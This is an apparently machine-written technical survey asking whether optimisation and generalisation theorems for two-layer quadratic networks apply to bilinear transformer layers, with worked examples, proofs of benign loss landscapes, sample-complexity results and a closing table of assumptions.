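# Whether the theory of two-layer quadratic networks carries over to deep bilinear transformers

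## Quadratic networks, bilinear layers and bilinear transformers

A two-layer quadratic network is a small neural network in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the entries of a vector x and squares it. The output is a weighted sum of these squares. Theorists like these networks because they can prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent (the usual training method, which lowers the error through many small changes to the weights) finds the best possible weights. Under further assumptions about the data, they can also predict the remaining error.

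A bilinear layer, a component of larger networks, multiplies two different weighted sums where a quadratic network squares one. The two compute the same kind of function, because any product can be written as a difference of two squares. Researchers have trained transformers, the architecture of current language models, with bilinear layers in order to study the weights algebraically. It is less obvious whether the theory of the small network carries over to these transformers, because most of the theorems assume a single output while a transformer layer has hundreds. A transformer also stacks its layers and places other operations between them.

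### The two-layer quadratic network

Take an input x with d entries and a network with m hidden units. Hidden unit k has a weight vector wₖ and an output weight aₖ, and the network computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + a₂(w₂·x)² + … + aₘ(wₘ·x)²

where w·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Multiplying out one square gives a sum over all pairs of inputs: (w·x)² is the sum of wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ over every i and j. In matrix notation that is xᵀ(wwᵀ)x, where wwᵀ is the d × d table with wᵢwⱼ in row i and column j. Adding up the hidden units gives

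f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₘwₘwₘᵀ

The matrix S is symmetric, so its entry in row i and column j equals its entry in row j and column i. However wide the network is, one symmetric matrix with d(d+1)/2 free entries describes all of it, which is 5,050 entries for 100 inputs.

By the spectral theorem, every symmetric d × d matrix S is a sum λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + λ_d v_d v_dᵀ, where the vectors v (the eigenvectors) have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the numbers λ (the eigenvalues) are real. This sum already has the form of a quadratic network with d hidden units, so d units are enough for any S. *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) points out that further units add no expressive power. If every output weight is positive, f(x) is never negative and S has no negative eigenvalues.

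Fitting S directly is ordinary linear regression with the products xᵢxⱼ as inputs, and an eigendecomposition then yields the weights. The squared error is convex in S, so every local minimum is a global minimum. However, gradient descent updates the weights a and w, and S depends on products of these, so the error is not convex in the weights. Theorems about training have to account for this. A two-layer quadratic network can compute only quadratic functions, however wide it is, while two-layer networks with more common hidden units can approximate almost any continuous function if they are wide enough.

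### The bilinear layer

An ordinary multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer that a bilinear layer replaces, multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In textbooks the function is usually ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. In 2016 Dauphin and colleagues proposed the gated linear unit, which takes two linear maps of the input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. They also suggested leaving out the nonlinear function, and credited this "bilinear" version to Mnih and Hinton (2007). Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested the whole family in transformers. He wanted to improve language models, and offered no explanation for the good results. Because these layers have three matrices where the ordinary MLP has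 two, he cut the hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters the same.

In the notation of Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a bilinear layer is

g(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. L and R each have r rows, one per hidden unit, and D maps the r products down to the outputs. Writing L_h and R_h for the h-th rows, output i is the sum over h of D_ih (L_h·x)(R_h·x). Multiply that out, and the coefficient of xⱼxₖ in output i is

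B_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

These coefficients form a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices where a matrix has two. The formula writes this tensor as a sum of r terms, each the product of one column of D, one row of L and one row of R. Mathematicians call such a sum a CP decomposition. Storing the three matrices can take much less space than storing the tensor. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has about 134 million entries, while the matrices have about 3.1 million in total.

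One often cares about a single output direction u, such as the one that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5. Summing the slices of the tensor, weighted by the entries of u, gives a d × d matrix Q with u·g(x) = xᵀQx. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call Q an interaction matrix because each entry measures how strongly a pair of inputs jointly affects the output.

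The matrix Q computed from the weights need not be symmetric, but only its symmetric part affects the output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero for every input x. We can therefore drop A and keep the symmetric part, which has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. From here on, "interaction matrix" means this symmetric matrix. Two different symmetric matrices always give different quadratic functions, so we can check whether two layers compute the same function by comparing their symmetric parts.

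Many layers add constants, called biases, and compute D((Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c)). Appending a constant 1 to the input and adding b and c as an extra column of L and R, respectively, turns this into the bias-free formula in d + 1 dimensions. Multiplying out the bracket gives the products Lx ⊙ Rx, the linear term c ⊙ Lx + b ⊙ Rx, and the constant b ⊙ c. Without biases, the layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot compute a nonzero linear function. Pearce and colleagues did not find this to be a handicap on real tasks and left biases out of most of their models, but one toy classifier needed them to learn a threshold.

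### From products to squares

The link between the two kinds of network is an identity from school algebra:

uv = ¼[(u + v)² − (u − v)²]

Put u = L_h·x and v = R_h·x. The product in hidden unit h becomes

(L_h·x)(R_h·x) = ¼((L_h + R_h)·x)² − ¼((L_h − R_h)·x)²

One bilinear unit is thus equivalent to two squared units, with weight vectors L_h + R_h and L_h − R_h and output weights of equal size and opposite sign. A bilinear layer with r hidden units is therefore a quadratic network with 2r squared units, which all the outputs share. Conversely, setting R equal to L turns every product into a square, so a quadratic network with m hidden units is a bilinear layer with m hidden units. The two families contain the same functions, and the widths they need to represent a function differ by at most a factor of two.

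The smallest interesting case is the function x₁x₂. As a bilinear layer it needs one hidden unit, with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1. The raw interaction matrix has a single 1 in its upper right corner. Its symmetric part S has ½ in both off-diagonal corners and zeros on the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of S are +½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Written as a quadratic network, then,

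x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

which is the identity again. No quadratic network with only positive output weights can compute this function, because x₁x₂ is negative at (1, −1).

The example is typical in this respect. The interaction matrix of a single bilinear unit has eigenvalues ½(L_h·R_h ± |L_h||R_h|), and the rest are zero, so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless the two rows are parallel. Some of the theory of quadratic networks, including the analysis in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019), fixes all the output weights at +1. Such theorems generally don't cover bilinear layers.

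A "two-layer" quadratic network corresponds to one bilinear layer in a transformer. Theorists call the network xᵀSx "two-layer" because they count the hidden units and the output weights separately, although Kazemipour and colleagues call it "single-layer quadratic-linear". A theorem about two-layer quadratic networks therefore applies to a single bilinear layer on its own and does not cover a stack of two.

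### What surrounds the layer in a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each. These vectors start the residual stream, a running sum at every position. Each block of the transformer reads from the stream and adds its results back, in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it has access to. The layer computes the weights by scoring pairs of positions and applying softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to one. The MLP step then works on each position separately. Normalisation steps in between rescale the vectors to a standard size, which involves dividing by a square root. A final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

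A bilinear transformer replaces the MLPs with bilinear layers and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged. Pearce and colleagues did this in a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, a residual stream of width 512 and 2,048 hidden units per layer. Each MLP in such a model is exactly quadratic in its input, but the model as a whole is not a polynomial because softmax and normalisation are not.

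Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace softmax too, using the entry-by-entry product of two linear attention patterns. They also reduce normalisation to a single number, computed from the first token, which rescales the whole sequence just before the final scores. They too call the result a bilinear transformer, though the language model on which they tested their method has two attention layers and no MLPs. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning (2025)* uses the name for a third design, in which bilinear layers alternate with attention that is linear in its scores. Because the term covers all of these designs, a claim about bilinear transformers is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of attention the model has. In the broad sense, a bilinear transformer is any transformer whose MLPs are bilinear layers.

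None of these designs is common in practice. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed language models still use gated layers that keep the nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues converted a pretrained model of 1.1 billion parameters to a bilinear one by fine-tuning, with a small loss in accuracy, so the survey slightly overstates the difficulty when it says that a bilinear model must be trained from scratch.

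### Why interpretability researchers took up bilinear layers

Sharkey (2023) first proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. He started from a gap in the mathematical framework that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 for transformers with only attention layers. Once the attention weights are known, such a model is linear and can be multiplied out into a sum of separate paths from input to output. The framework did not cover MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because nobody could multiply out their nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) describe two obstacles in *Weight-based Decomposition*. The function usually creates interactions of every order between the inputs, and it acts on individual neurons, so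 one cannot freely switch to more meaningful directions.

The output of a bilinear layer can be expanded into a sum of terms, and Sharkey did this for a transformer with one block. The MLP's input is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads, and the layer multiplies two linear transformations of this input. The expansion has terms that multiply the embedding by itself, the embedding by a head's output (in two ways, depending on which matrix each passes through), or one head's output by another's. Sharkey kept softmax, so the attention weights still depend on the input and appear in the formula as given coefficients. He left deeper models to the reader as "lengthy exercises".

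His second argument concerned features, the directions in a network's internal vectors that seem to stand for particular things. Suppose the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, a mixture of two features. Write B(p, q) for the layer's output when L acts on p and R acts on q. Then the output is

a₁²B(d₁, d₁) + a₁a₂[B(d₁, d₂) + B(d₂, d₁)] + a₂²B(d₂, d₂)

Adding features adds terms, but each term still involves at most two features. A ReLU layer's output can't be written as such a sum, because whether a hidden unit is on or off depends on all the active features together. This mattered to Sharkey because networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, possibly exponentially more, which would make listing them all hopeless. He hoped that one could instead understand a smaller set of parts from which a layer constructs its features. He described this proposal as speculative and its success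 as an empirical question. He also suggested that bilinear layers might be suited to a mathematical study of learning, as deep linear networks had been, but he offered no results about learning, only algebra about weights that are already trained.

### Three meanings of "tractable"

People who call quadratic or bilinear networks tractable can mean any of three things. One is exact weight analysis, which means computing some property of the network's function, such as the eigenvalues of an interaction matrix, from the weights alone and without approximation. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an entire transformer, including softmax and normalisation, as one linear operator, but this is not exact weight analysis because the operator's entries change with every input.

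Another meaning is identifiability, where the function determines the weights up to changes that leave the function the same, such as renumbering the hidden units or doubling one row while halving its partner. Finite identifiability is weaker and allows a finite number of different solutions. The remaining meaning is a training guarantee, which is a proof that some training method reaches the lowest possible error or an error of a stated size.

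The quadratic network itself shows that the first and the last can hold where identifiability fails. In the setting of *Stationary Points*, with every output weight at +1, stack the hidden weights as the rows of a matrix W. The function depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating W into OW, for any orthogonal matrix O, leaves that product as it was. For instance

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

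so two networks with quite different hidden units compute one function, and a continuum of others lies between them. The error surface is benign all the same: any point where the gradient vanishes and W has full rank is a global optimum. Anyone who wants to read meaning into an individual hidden unit should be uneasy about this, since training could as well have produced a rotated set.

Exact analysis does not guarantee successful training either, because the algebra applies equally to badly trained weights. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example in which the target is a quadratic function that is positive on all the data, and the network starts with every hidden weight at zero and every output weight negative. Any small change to the weights either leaves the output at zero or makes it negative, which is further from the target. The network is therefore at a spurious local minimum, a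 point that no small step improves although better solutions exist elsewhere. Its matrix S is still easy to compute, since it is zero.

Identifiability does not help with training. It means that only one set of weights computes a given function, but a training method may still be unable to find those weights. Kazemipour and colleagues cite a hardness result, based on a comparison with tensor decomposition, for networks whose hidden units cube their inputs. According to this result, no fast algorithm beats a trivial guess when the width is well above d^1.5 and well below d². This would remain true even if someone proved that the weights were unique. Such a proof also would not provide a way to compute anything from the weights. For example, a ReLU network would still have no interaction matrix even if someone showed that its function determines its weights.

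Training guarantees do not require the network to have an algebraic form. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) proves that gradient descent converges from a good enough starting point for a broad set of hidden-unit functions. Such a proof bounds the trained network's error but does not explain how the network works internally.

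A single bilinear layer can always be analyzed exactly from its weights, because the identities above hold for any weights. The other two properties, that the function determines the weights and that proofs cover the training, depend on conditions, nearly all of which a transformer changes. Each of its layers has many outputs and a limited number of hidden units, its inputs come from text, and its layers are stacked along a residual stream with attention in between. For each of these changes, one has to check separately whether the function can still be computed from the weights, whether it still determines them, and whether any proof still covers the training.

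## What is proved about training a two-layer quadratic network

There are two kinds of guarantees for a two-layer quadratic network with one output. The first kind shows that, with enough hidden units, the error surface for a given set of examples has no minima where gradient descent could get stuck. The second kind assumes that another quadratic network produced the labels, which makes it possible to also study how many examples training needs and how much error remains. Both kinds rely on the loss being convex in the matrix S.

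Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. On example i the network's error is rᵢ = xᵢᵀSxᵢ − yᵢ, and the squared loss is

L = (r₁² + … + rₙ²) / 2n

### How an extra hidden unit removes a bad minimum

A small example shows what can go wrong in training. The network has two inputs, one hidden unit and an output weight of +1, so it computes f(x) = (w·x)². The data are five copies of the input (1, 0) with label 1, five copies of (0, 1) with label 1, and one copy of (1, 1) with label 4. The weight vector w = (1, 1) fits all eleven examples exactly.

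At w = (1, −1) the network fits the first ten examples but outputs 0 on the last one, where it should output 4. The sum of squared errors is 16. If we move the weights a little, to (1 + p, −1 + q), the sum becomes approximately

16 + 20p² + 20q² − 8(p + q)²

which is larger than 16 for all small p and q that are not both zero. Any small step harms the ten examples more than it helps the eleventh, so this is a spurious local minimum.

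Adding a second hidden unit, also with output weight +1 and with the small weight vector ε(1, 1), raises the output by ε² on the first ten examples and by 4ε² on the last. The sum of squared errors is then 16 − 32ε² + 26ε⁴, which is below 16 when ε is small. Gradient descent can therefore leave the point that was a minimum for the narrower network.

### The general argument

The same thing happens in any dimension. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to S:

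G = (r₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + rₙxₙxₙᵀ) / n

Because the loss is convex in S, a network with G = 0 has the lowest possible loss. But training changes the weight vectors, and the gradient with respect to wₖ is 2aₖGwₖ. These gradients are all zero whenever G sends every weight vector to zero, which can happen even if G is not zero. In the example, G is a negative multiple of the 2×2 matrix of ones, which sends (1, −1) to zero.

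To rule out such points we need a spare direction. Suppose that all output weights are nonzero and that the hidden weight vectors are linearly dependent. Then there are numbers cₖ, not all zero, for which the sum of cₖaₖwₖ is zero. Choose any vector b and move every wₖ to wₖ + εcₖb. The changes to S of order ε cancel, and what remains is

S + ε²q bbᵀ, with q = a₁c₁² + … + aₘcₘ²

The loss changes by ε²q(bᵀGb) plus a term of order ε⁴. It cannot fall at a local minimum, so q(bᵀGb) must be at least zero for every b.

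With positive output weights, d hidden units are enough. If the weight vectors span all d dimensions, G sends every vector to zero and so is zero itself. If they do not, they must be linearly dependent, because there are at least d of them. In that case q is positive, so bᵀGb ≥ 0 for every b. Compare the network with any rival that also has positive output weights, and call its matrix S′. Convexity gives

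L(S′) ≥ L(S) + tr(GS′) − tr(GS)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term tr(GS) is a weighted sum of the numbers wₖᵀGwₖ, all of which are zero. The term tr(GS′) is a positively weighted sum of such numbers for the rival's weight vectors, and none of these is negative. So the rival's loss is no lower, and the local minimum is a global one.

If the output weights have both signs, the same argument works with 2d hidden units, d of each sign. If the weight vectors of either group span all d dimensions, G is zero. Otherwise each group is linearly dependent and has a spare direction. The positive group gives a positive q, so bᵀGb ≥ 0 for every b, and the negative group gives a negative q, so bᵀGb ≤ 0 for every b. Since G is symmetric, it must then be zero, so the network is again at the global minimum, now among all quadratic functions.

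The argument uses only first and second derivatives, so it also shows that every stationary point other than a global minimum is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downward in some direction. A general theorem from 2016 shows that gradient descent with a random start and small steps almost never converges to a strict saddle. However, the argument does not limit how long the descent takes.

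### Theorems for any data set

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee prove the version with both signs in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*. They use the squared loss and train only the hidden weights. The fixed output weights must include at least d positive and at least d negative values, so the network has at least 2d hidden units. Under these conditions, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict for any inputs and labels.

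They also show that the minimum loss is zero for almost every set of inputs when n is between d and a constant times d². The condition G = 0 means that the sum of the matrices rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ is zero. If n is at most d(d+1)/2, the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are linearly independent for almost all inputs, so every rᵢ must be zero. A network with 100 inputs can therefore fit 5,050 examples exactly, even if their labels are random. This guarantee covers only training error, because a network that fits random labels has learned nothing it could use on new inputs.

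The theorem is stated for fixed output weights, but it also covers some local minima of joint training. Any such minimum is also a local minimum in the hidden weights alone, so the theorem applies if the output weights there include d positive and d negative ones. The theorem does not rule out that training changes the signs along the way. The spurious minimum that Kazemipour and colleagues constructed falls outside the theorem because all its output weights are negative. If those weights were fixed, that network would be the best one available, because its output could never rise above zero. It is a bad minimum only because training could in principle make the output weights positive.

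*Theoretical insights* also contains a theorem for output weights that all have the same sign, which needs only d hidden units. The labels must come from another quadratic network whose output weights have that sign, and n must again lie between d and a constant times d². The theorem also bounds the loss at any point where the gradient is small and the loss does not curve downward much in any direction, provided that the inputs are Gaussian, the output weights are equal, and there are more than d hidden units and at least about d log d examples. Known variants of gradient descent find such points in polynomial time, so this result, unlike the one for both signs, bounds the computation needed.

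In simulations, gradient descent succeeded with far fewer hidden units than the theorem for both signs requires. With 20 inputs and 100 examples from a quadratic network, the theorem requires 40 units, but the probability that gradient descent succeeded from every random start passed one half at a width of about 5.5. The number of hidden weights passes the number of examples at roughly the same width.

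Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, extend the result for positive weights beyond the squared loss. They fix every output weight at +1 and allow any loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, which includes the logistic loss used for classification. They also allow weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared hidden weights. With at least d hidden units, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, whatever the inputs. The labels don't have to come from a quadratic network, because the comparison with a rival network works for any labels.

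Du and Lee's better-known result replaces the condition m ≥ d with m(m+1)/2 > n, or a width of about √(2n). With 1,000 examples, 45 hidden units would be enough even if the input had thousands of entries. The theorem holds only for a loss with an added random term tr(CWᵀW), though the abstract presents it as a result about training in general. The rows of W are again the hidden weight vectors, and C is a small random matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

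The random term C ensures that there is a spare direction. At a stationary point, every hidden weight vector is sent to zero by a matrix equal to C plus a multiple of the identity from the weight decay plus a combination of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. If the m weight vectors were linearly independent, this matrix's null space would have at least m dimensions, which imposes m(m+1)/2 conditions on the matrix. Only the n coefficients of the combination can be adjusted to meet these conditions, so when n is less than m(m+1)/2, a random C meets them with probability zero. The weight vectors are therefore linearly dependent with probability one, and the argument with the spare direction applies. If the largest allowed size of C is δ, the solution's penalised loss exceeds the true minimum by at most δ times the sum of squared weights at that minimum. Choosing a small enough δ makes this excess as small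 as one likes, but Du and Lee leave open whether the unperturbed loss has bad minima at this width.

Two further results consider the average over a distribution of inputs. In *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) report that Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2019) proved the theorem for width 2d for the population loss, the average over all possible inputs. In *Stationary Points*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik study output weights of +1 and a target network with at least d hidden units. According to Martin and colleagues, Gamarnik and colleagues prove that with high probability the loss of any rank-deficient W exceeds a fixed positive number. If training starts below this number and only lowers the loss, it cannot reach a rank-deficient point. Any stationary point it reaches has full rank and is therefore a global optimum.

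### How many examples determine the target

A network with zero training error may still have learned the wrong function. Theorists study this with a teacher–student set-up, in which one quadratic network, the student, trains on random inputs labelled by another, the teacher. The teacher has m* hidden units and matrix S*. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so d(d+1)/2 examples in general position determine S*, and the question is whether fewer are enough.

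A student with positive output weights can only represent matrices without negative eigenvalues, and this restriction can make the teacher's matrix S* the only one that fits the data. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) proves this for Gaussian inputs, a teacher with one hidden unit and a student with at least d hidden units. As d grows, the probability that another matrix also fits the data tends to one if there are n ≤ 2d examples. With more than 2d examples, there is a positive probability that only S* fits, but the theorem does not show that this probability tends to one.

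For wider teachers they offer a count, which they describe as heuristic. The difference S − S* can have at most m* negative eigenvalues, since S has none and S* has rank m*. In a basis that makes the block for the other d − m* directions diagonal, such a matrix has

d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2

nonzero entries, and they take this to be the number of examples needed. For fixed m* and large d it is about (m* + 1)d. With 100 inputs and a teacher of five units the formula gives 585 examples instead of 5,050. Simulations of gradient descent with 4, 8 and 16 inputs agreed with it.

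Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to zero training loss from a random start if the network has at least d hidden units. Together with the threshold, this means that a student with d or more units can learn a one-unit teacher from just over 2d examples.

Learning a one-unit teacher amounts to recovering a vector from the squares of its dot products with known vectors, a problem called phase retrieval. In a concurrent numerical study, gradient descent on a one-unit student needed about 7d examples. Extra hidden units thus let gradient descent succeed with fewer examples, even though the larger network has many more weights to fit. Part of this advantage is specific to gradient descent, since message-passing algorithms, which iteratively update estimates of the unknowns, need only about 1.13d examples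 and no extra units.

### Weight decay as a penalty on S

Weight decay adds λ(|w₁|² + … + |wₘ|²) to the loss. If every output weight is +1, the sum in brackets equals the trace of S, because each wₖwₖᵀ has trace |wₖ|². The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of S, none of which is negative here, so weight decay penalizes exactly that sum.

With output weights of +1 and −1, the sum of squared weights is at least the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which for a symmetric matrix is called the nuclear norm. The two sums are equal when the weight vectors are eigenvectors scaled to the right length. Penalising the nuclear norm tends to set small eigenvalues to exactly zero, just as a penalty on absolute values in linear regression sets small coefficients to zero. Weight decay therefore favours functions that a narrow network could compute, however wide the network in training is.

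Du and Lee bound the gap between the error on new inputs and the error on training inputs by a constant times M²√(d/n), where d is the input dimension, n is the number of training examples and M² is a bound on the sum of squared hidden weights. The result holds for Gaussian inputs, at least d log d examples and a loss with bounded slope. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, which explains why extra units need not lead to a larger error on new data. If a small network with k₀ units, each of bounded size, fits the data, then on the order of dk₀² examples suffice for a given accuracy. The bound is an upper limit and may be far from the actual error.

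### Exact errors in high dimensions

Maillard and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error that any method could achieve on random teachers of this kind. The formula applies in the limit where d tends to infinity, the teacher's width grows in proportion to d, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d². A later paper proved it rigorously. The formula provides a baseline, but does not guarantee that gradient descent achieves this error.

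Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, compute the error of the network that training with weight decay actually aims for, the global minimum of the penalised squared loss. The student has at least d hidden units with equal positive output weights, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels may contain noise of variance Δ. Write α for n/d² and λ̃ for λ√(m/d). They define μ_δ as the distribution of the eigenvalues of S* after one adds a random symmetric matrix whose own eigenvalues fill a semicircle of radius 2δ, and

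J(δ, b) = ∫ (x − b)² μ_δ(x) dx, taken over x > b

Two equations then determine δ and a second number ε:

4αδ − δ/ε = ∂₁J(δ, λ̃ε)

Q* + Δ/2 + 2αδ² − δ²/ε = J(δ, λ̃ε) − λ̃ε ∂₂J(δ, λ̃ε)

Here ∂₁ and ∂₂ are the derivatives with respect to the first and second arguments, and Q* is the mean squared eigenvalue of S*. Half the mean squared error on new inputs is 2αδ² − Δ/2.

According to the formulas, the eigenvalues of the learned matrix are distributed as if one had added random noise of strength δ to S*, subtracted λ̃ε from every eigenvalue, and replaced the negative results with zero. More data reduce the noise, and stronger weight decay increases the amount subtracted. The student's width affects the result only through λ̃, so a network with d hidden units and one with a thousand times as many reach the same error if the weight decay is adjusted to give both the same λ̃.

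To prove the theorem, Erba and colleagues first rewrite training exactly as a convex problem in S with the nuclear-norm penalty. They then replace the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix, with random symmetric matrices that have Gaussian entries, using earlier theorems on when this replacement leaves the limiting error unchanged. Finally, they analyse a message-passing algorithm whose fixed point solves the convex problem. The proof is rigorous for positive weight decay, although the main text states the theorem informally. A separate landscape theorem by Arjevani and colleagues (2025) rules out bad local minima at this width, so the formulas also describe gradient descent whenever it converges to a minimum. In simulations with 300 inputs, gradient descent matched the predicted error closely. The theorem also extends to output weights of +1 and −1 if there are at least d of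 each.

Their results on how many examples one needs rest partly on less rigorous steps, because they require setting the weight decay to zero or letting it shrink to zero. For a noise-free teacher with random weights and width m* = κ*d, where κ* is below one, they find that S* becomes the only matrix that fits the data at

n = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)d²/4

For wider teachers the threshold is d²/2, in agreement with the count of d(d+1)/2.

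For a very narrow teacher, this formula gives about d²/4, which differs from the threshold of 2d for one unit because the two groups define the network differently. Erba and colleagues subtract from each hidden unit its average over Gaussian inputs, so their network computes xᵀSx − tr S. Suppose E is a nonzero matrix without negative eigenvalues, and xᵢᵀExᵢ equals tr E on every example, which means that all inputs lie on the surface of one ellipsoid. Then S* + E fits the data as well as S* does. Such an ellipsoid exists for random inputs until n reaches about d²/4. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues subtract nothing, so in their network adding E would raise every output by tr E and spoil the fit.

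Erba and colleagues reject the heuristic count for teachers whose width grows with d, because it falls below d²/4. This objection is sound for networks with centred units. But the count originally referred to the uncentred network, where the ellipsoid argument does not apply and so does not refute it.

Weight decay reduces the number of examples needed in the centred case, because adding E increases the trace and therefore the penalty. As the weight decay shrinks to zero, the minimum recovers S* with fewer examples than are needed to make S* the only matrix that fits. With 100 inputs and a teacher of 20 units, the limiting formulas give about 2,600 examples for recovery and about 3,400 for S* to be the only fit, compared with 5,050 without any restriction on the eigenvalues.

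When the teacher is much narrower than d, though still wide in absolute terms, recovery takes n = 3m*d examples. Erba and colleagues also give the whole learning curve for this case, without noise and with vanishing weight decay. Below m*d/2 examples the error stays at its initial value of 1, so the student learns nothing useful. Between m*d/2 and 3m*d it equals

(2/9)s(4 − √(6s − 2))², with s = n/(m*d)

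and from there on it is zero. With noisy labels the error never reaches zero but eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as for the Bayes-optimal method.

### Training with unlimited data

If the student trains on the population loss, it no longer needs d hidden units. For standard Gaussian inputs this loss has a simple form. Up to a constant factor, it is

½‖S − S*‖² + ¼(tr(S − S*))²

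where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Martin and colleagues prove that with equal positive output weights, gradient flow from a random start converges to S* as soon as the student has as many hidden units as the teacher. This is the smallest width that could work, because a narrower student cannot represent a matrix of rank m*.

They also determine what a narrower student learns. Let μ₁ > μ₂ > … be the teacher's nonzero eigenvalues. A student with m units, fewer than m*, learns the teacher's first m eigenvectors, but with the eigenvalues μₖ + τ, where

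τ = (μₘ₊₁ + … + μₘ*) / (m + 2)

For a teacher with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and a student with one unit, τ is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, so the student learns the first direction with eigenvalue 4 instead of 3. The second part of the loss penalises errors in the trace, and the larger eigenvalue makes up for part of the missing trace. This is still the best a one-unit student can do. With Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, all local minima are global at any width, so in this setting bad minima like the one in the eleven-example network come from the data, not from the network alone.

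Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that, for students with at least d units, the population loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the training time t. In the long run, it falls either as 1/t² or exponentially, depending on the teacher's width and the input dimension.

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole course of training for teachers whose directions differ in importance. The directions are perpendicular, their number grows more slowly than d, and the j-th has an eigenvalue proportional to j⁻ᵖ for some exponent p. The units are centred, and the student's output weights are equal and positive. The authors wanted to use a network that learns its own features to explain the scaling laws of language models, whose loss falls as a power of model size and training data.

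They prove that gradient flow on the population loss learns the directions one after another. Measured in suitable units, the student picks up direction j at time jᵖ, quite suddenly, after a long period in which it has barely noticed that direction. The loss is therefore a staircase, but there are so many steps of decreasing height that it looks like a smooth curve. By time t the student has learned about t^(1/p) directions. When p is greater than ½, the squared eigenvalues of the directions still missing add up to roughly t^(−(2p−1)/p). A student with m units never learns more than m directions, which adds a second term:

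loss ≈ t^(−(2p−1)/p) + m^(−(2p−1))

For p = 1 this is 1/t + 1/m, so doubling the training time halves the first term and doubling the width halves the second. When p is below ½, the small eigenvalues together account for most of the loss, and the student's width must be proportional to the teacher's for the loss to fall appreciably.

The proof is difficult because the directions influence each other during training. Ben Arous and colleagues use the fact that S obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a type of differential equation with a known solution. A larger starting matrix leads to a larger solution at all later times, where "larger" means that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. This lets them bound the actual course of training from above and below by two simpler ones in which the directions do not interact.

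The same laws hold for online stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a fresh example, with the student's weight vectors constrained to stay perpendicular and of length one. For p above ½, the step size is about 1/d and learning the first J directions takes on the order of dJᵖ examples, both up to logarithmic factors. If all directions are equally important, the number of examples needed matches the smallest number with which any method could succeed, again up to logarithmic factors.

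### Which theorem needs which assumption

Every result above assumes one output and one hidden layer. The landscape theorems hold for any inputs, while the results on recovering a teacher network assume inputs that are Gaussian or behave like Gaussian inputs in the limit. Many also assume fixed output weights that all have the same sign, which excludes most bilinear layers.

| Result | Hidden units | Output weights | Data | Loss and training |
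|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Theoretical insights*, both signs | at least 2d | fixed, d or more of each sign | any | squared loss; no bad minima |
| *Theoretical insights*, one sign | at least d | fixed, one sign | labels from a teacher, n up to order d²; Gaussian inputs for the bound on computation | squared loss; no bad minima |
| Du and Lee, width d | at least d | all +1 | any | any smooth convex loss with weight decay; no bad minima |
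| Du and Lee, width about √(2n) | m(m+1)/2 > n | all +1 | any | as for width d, but with a random extra term in the loss |
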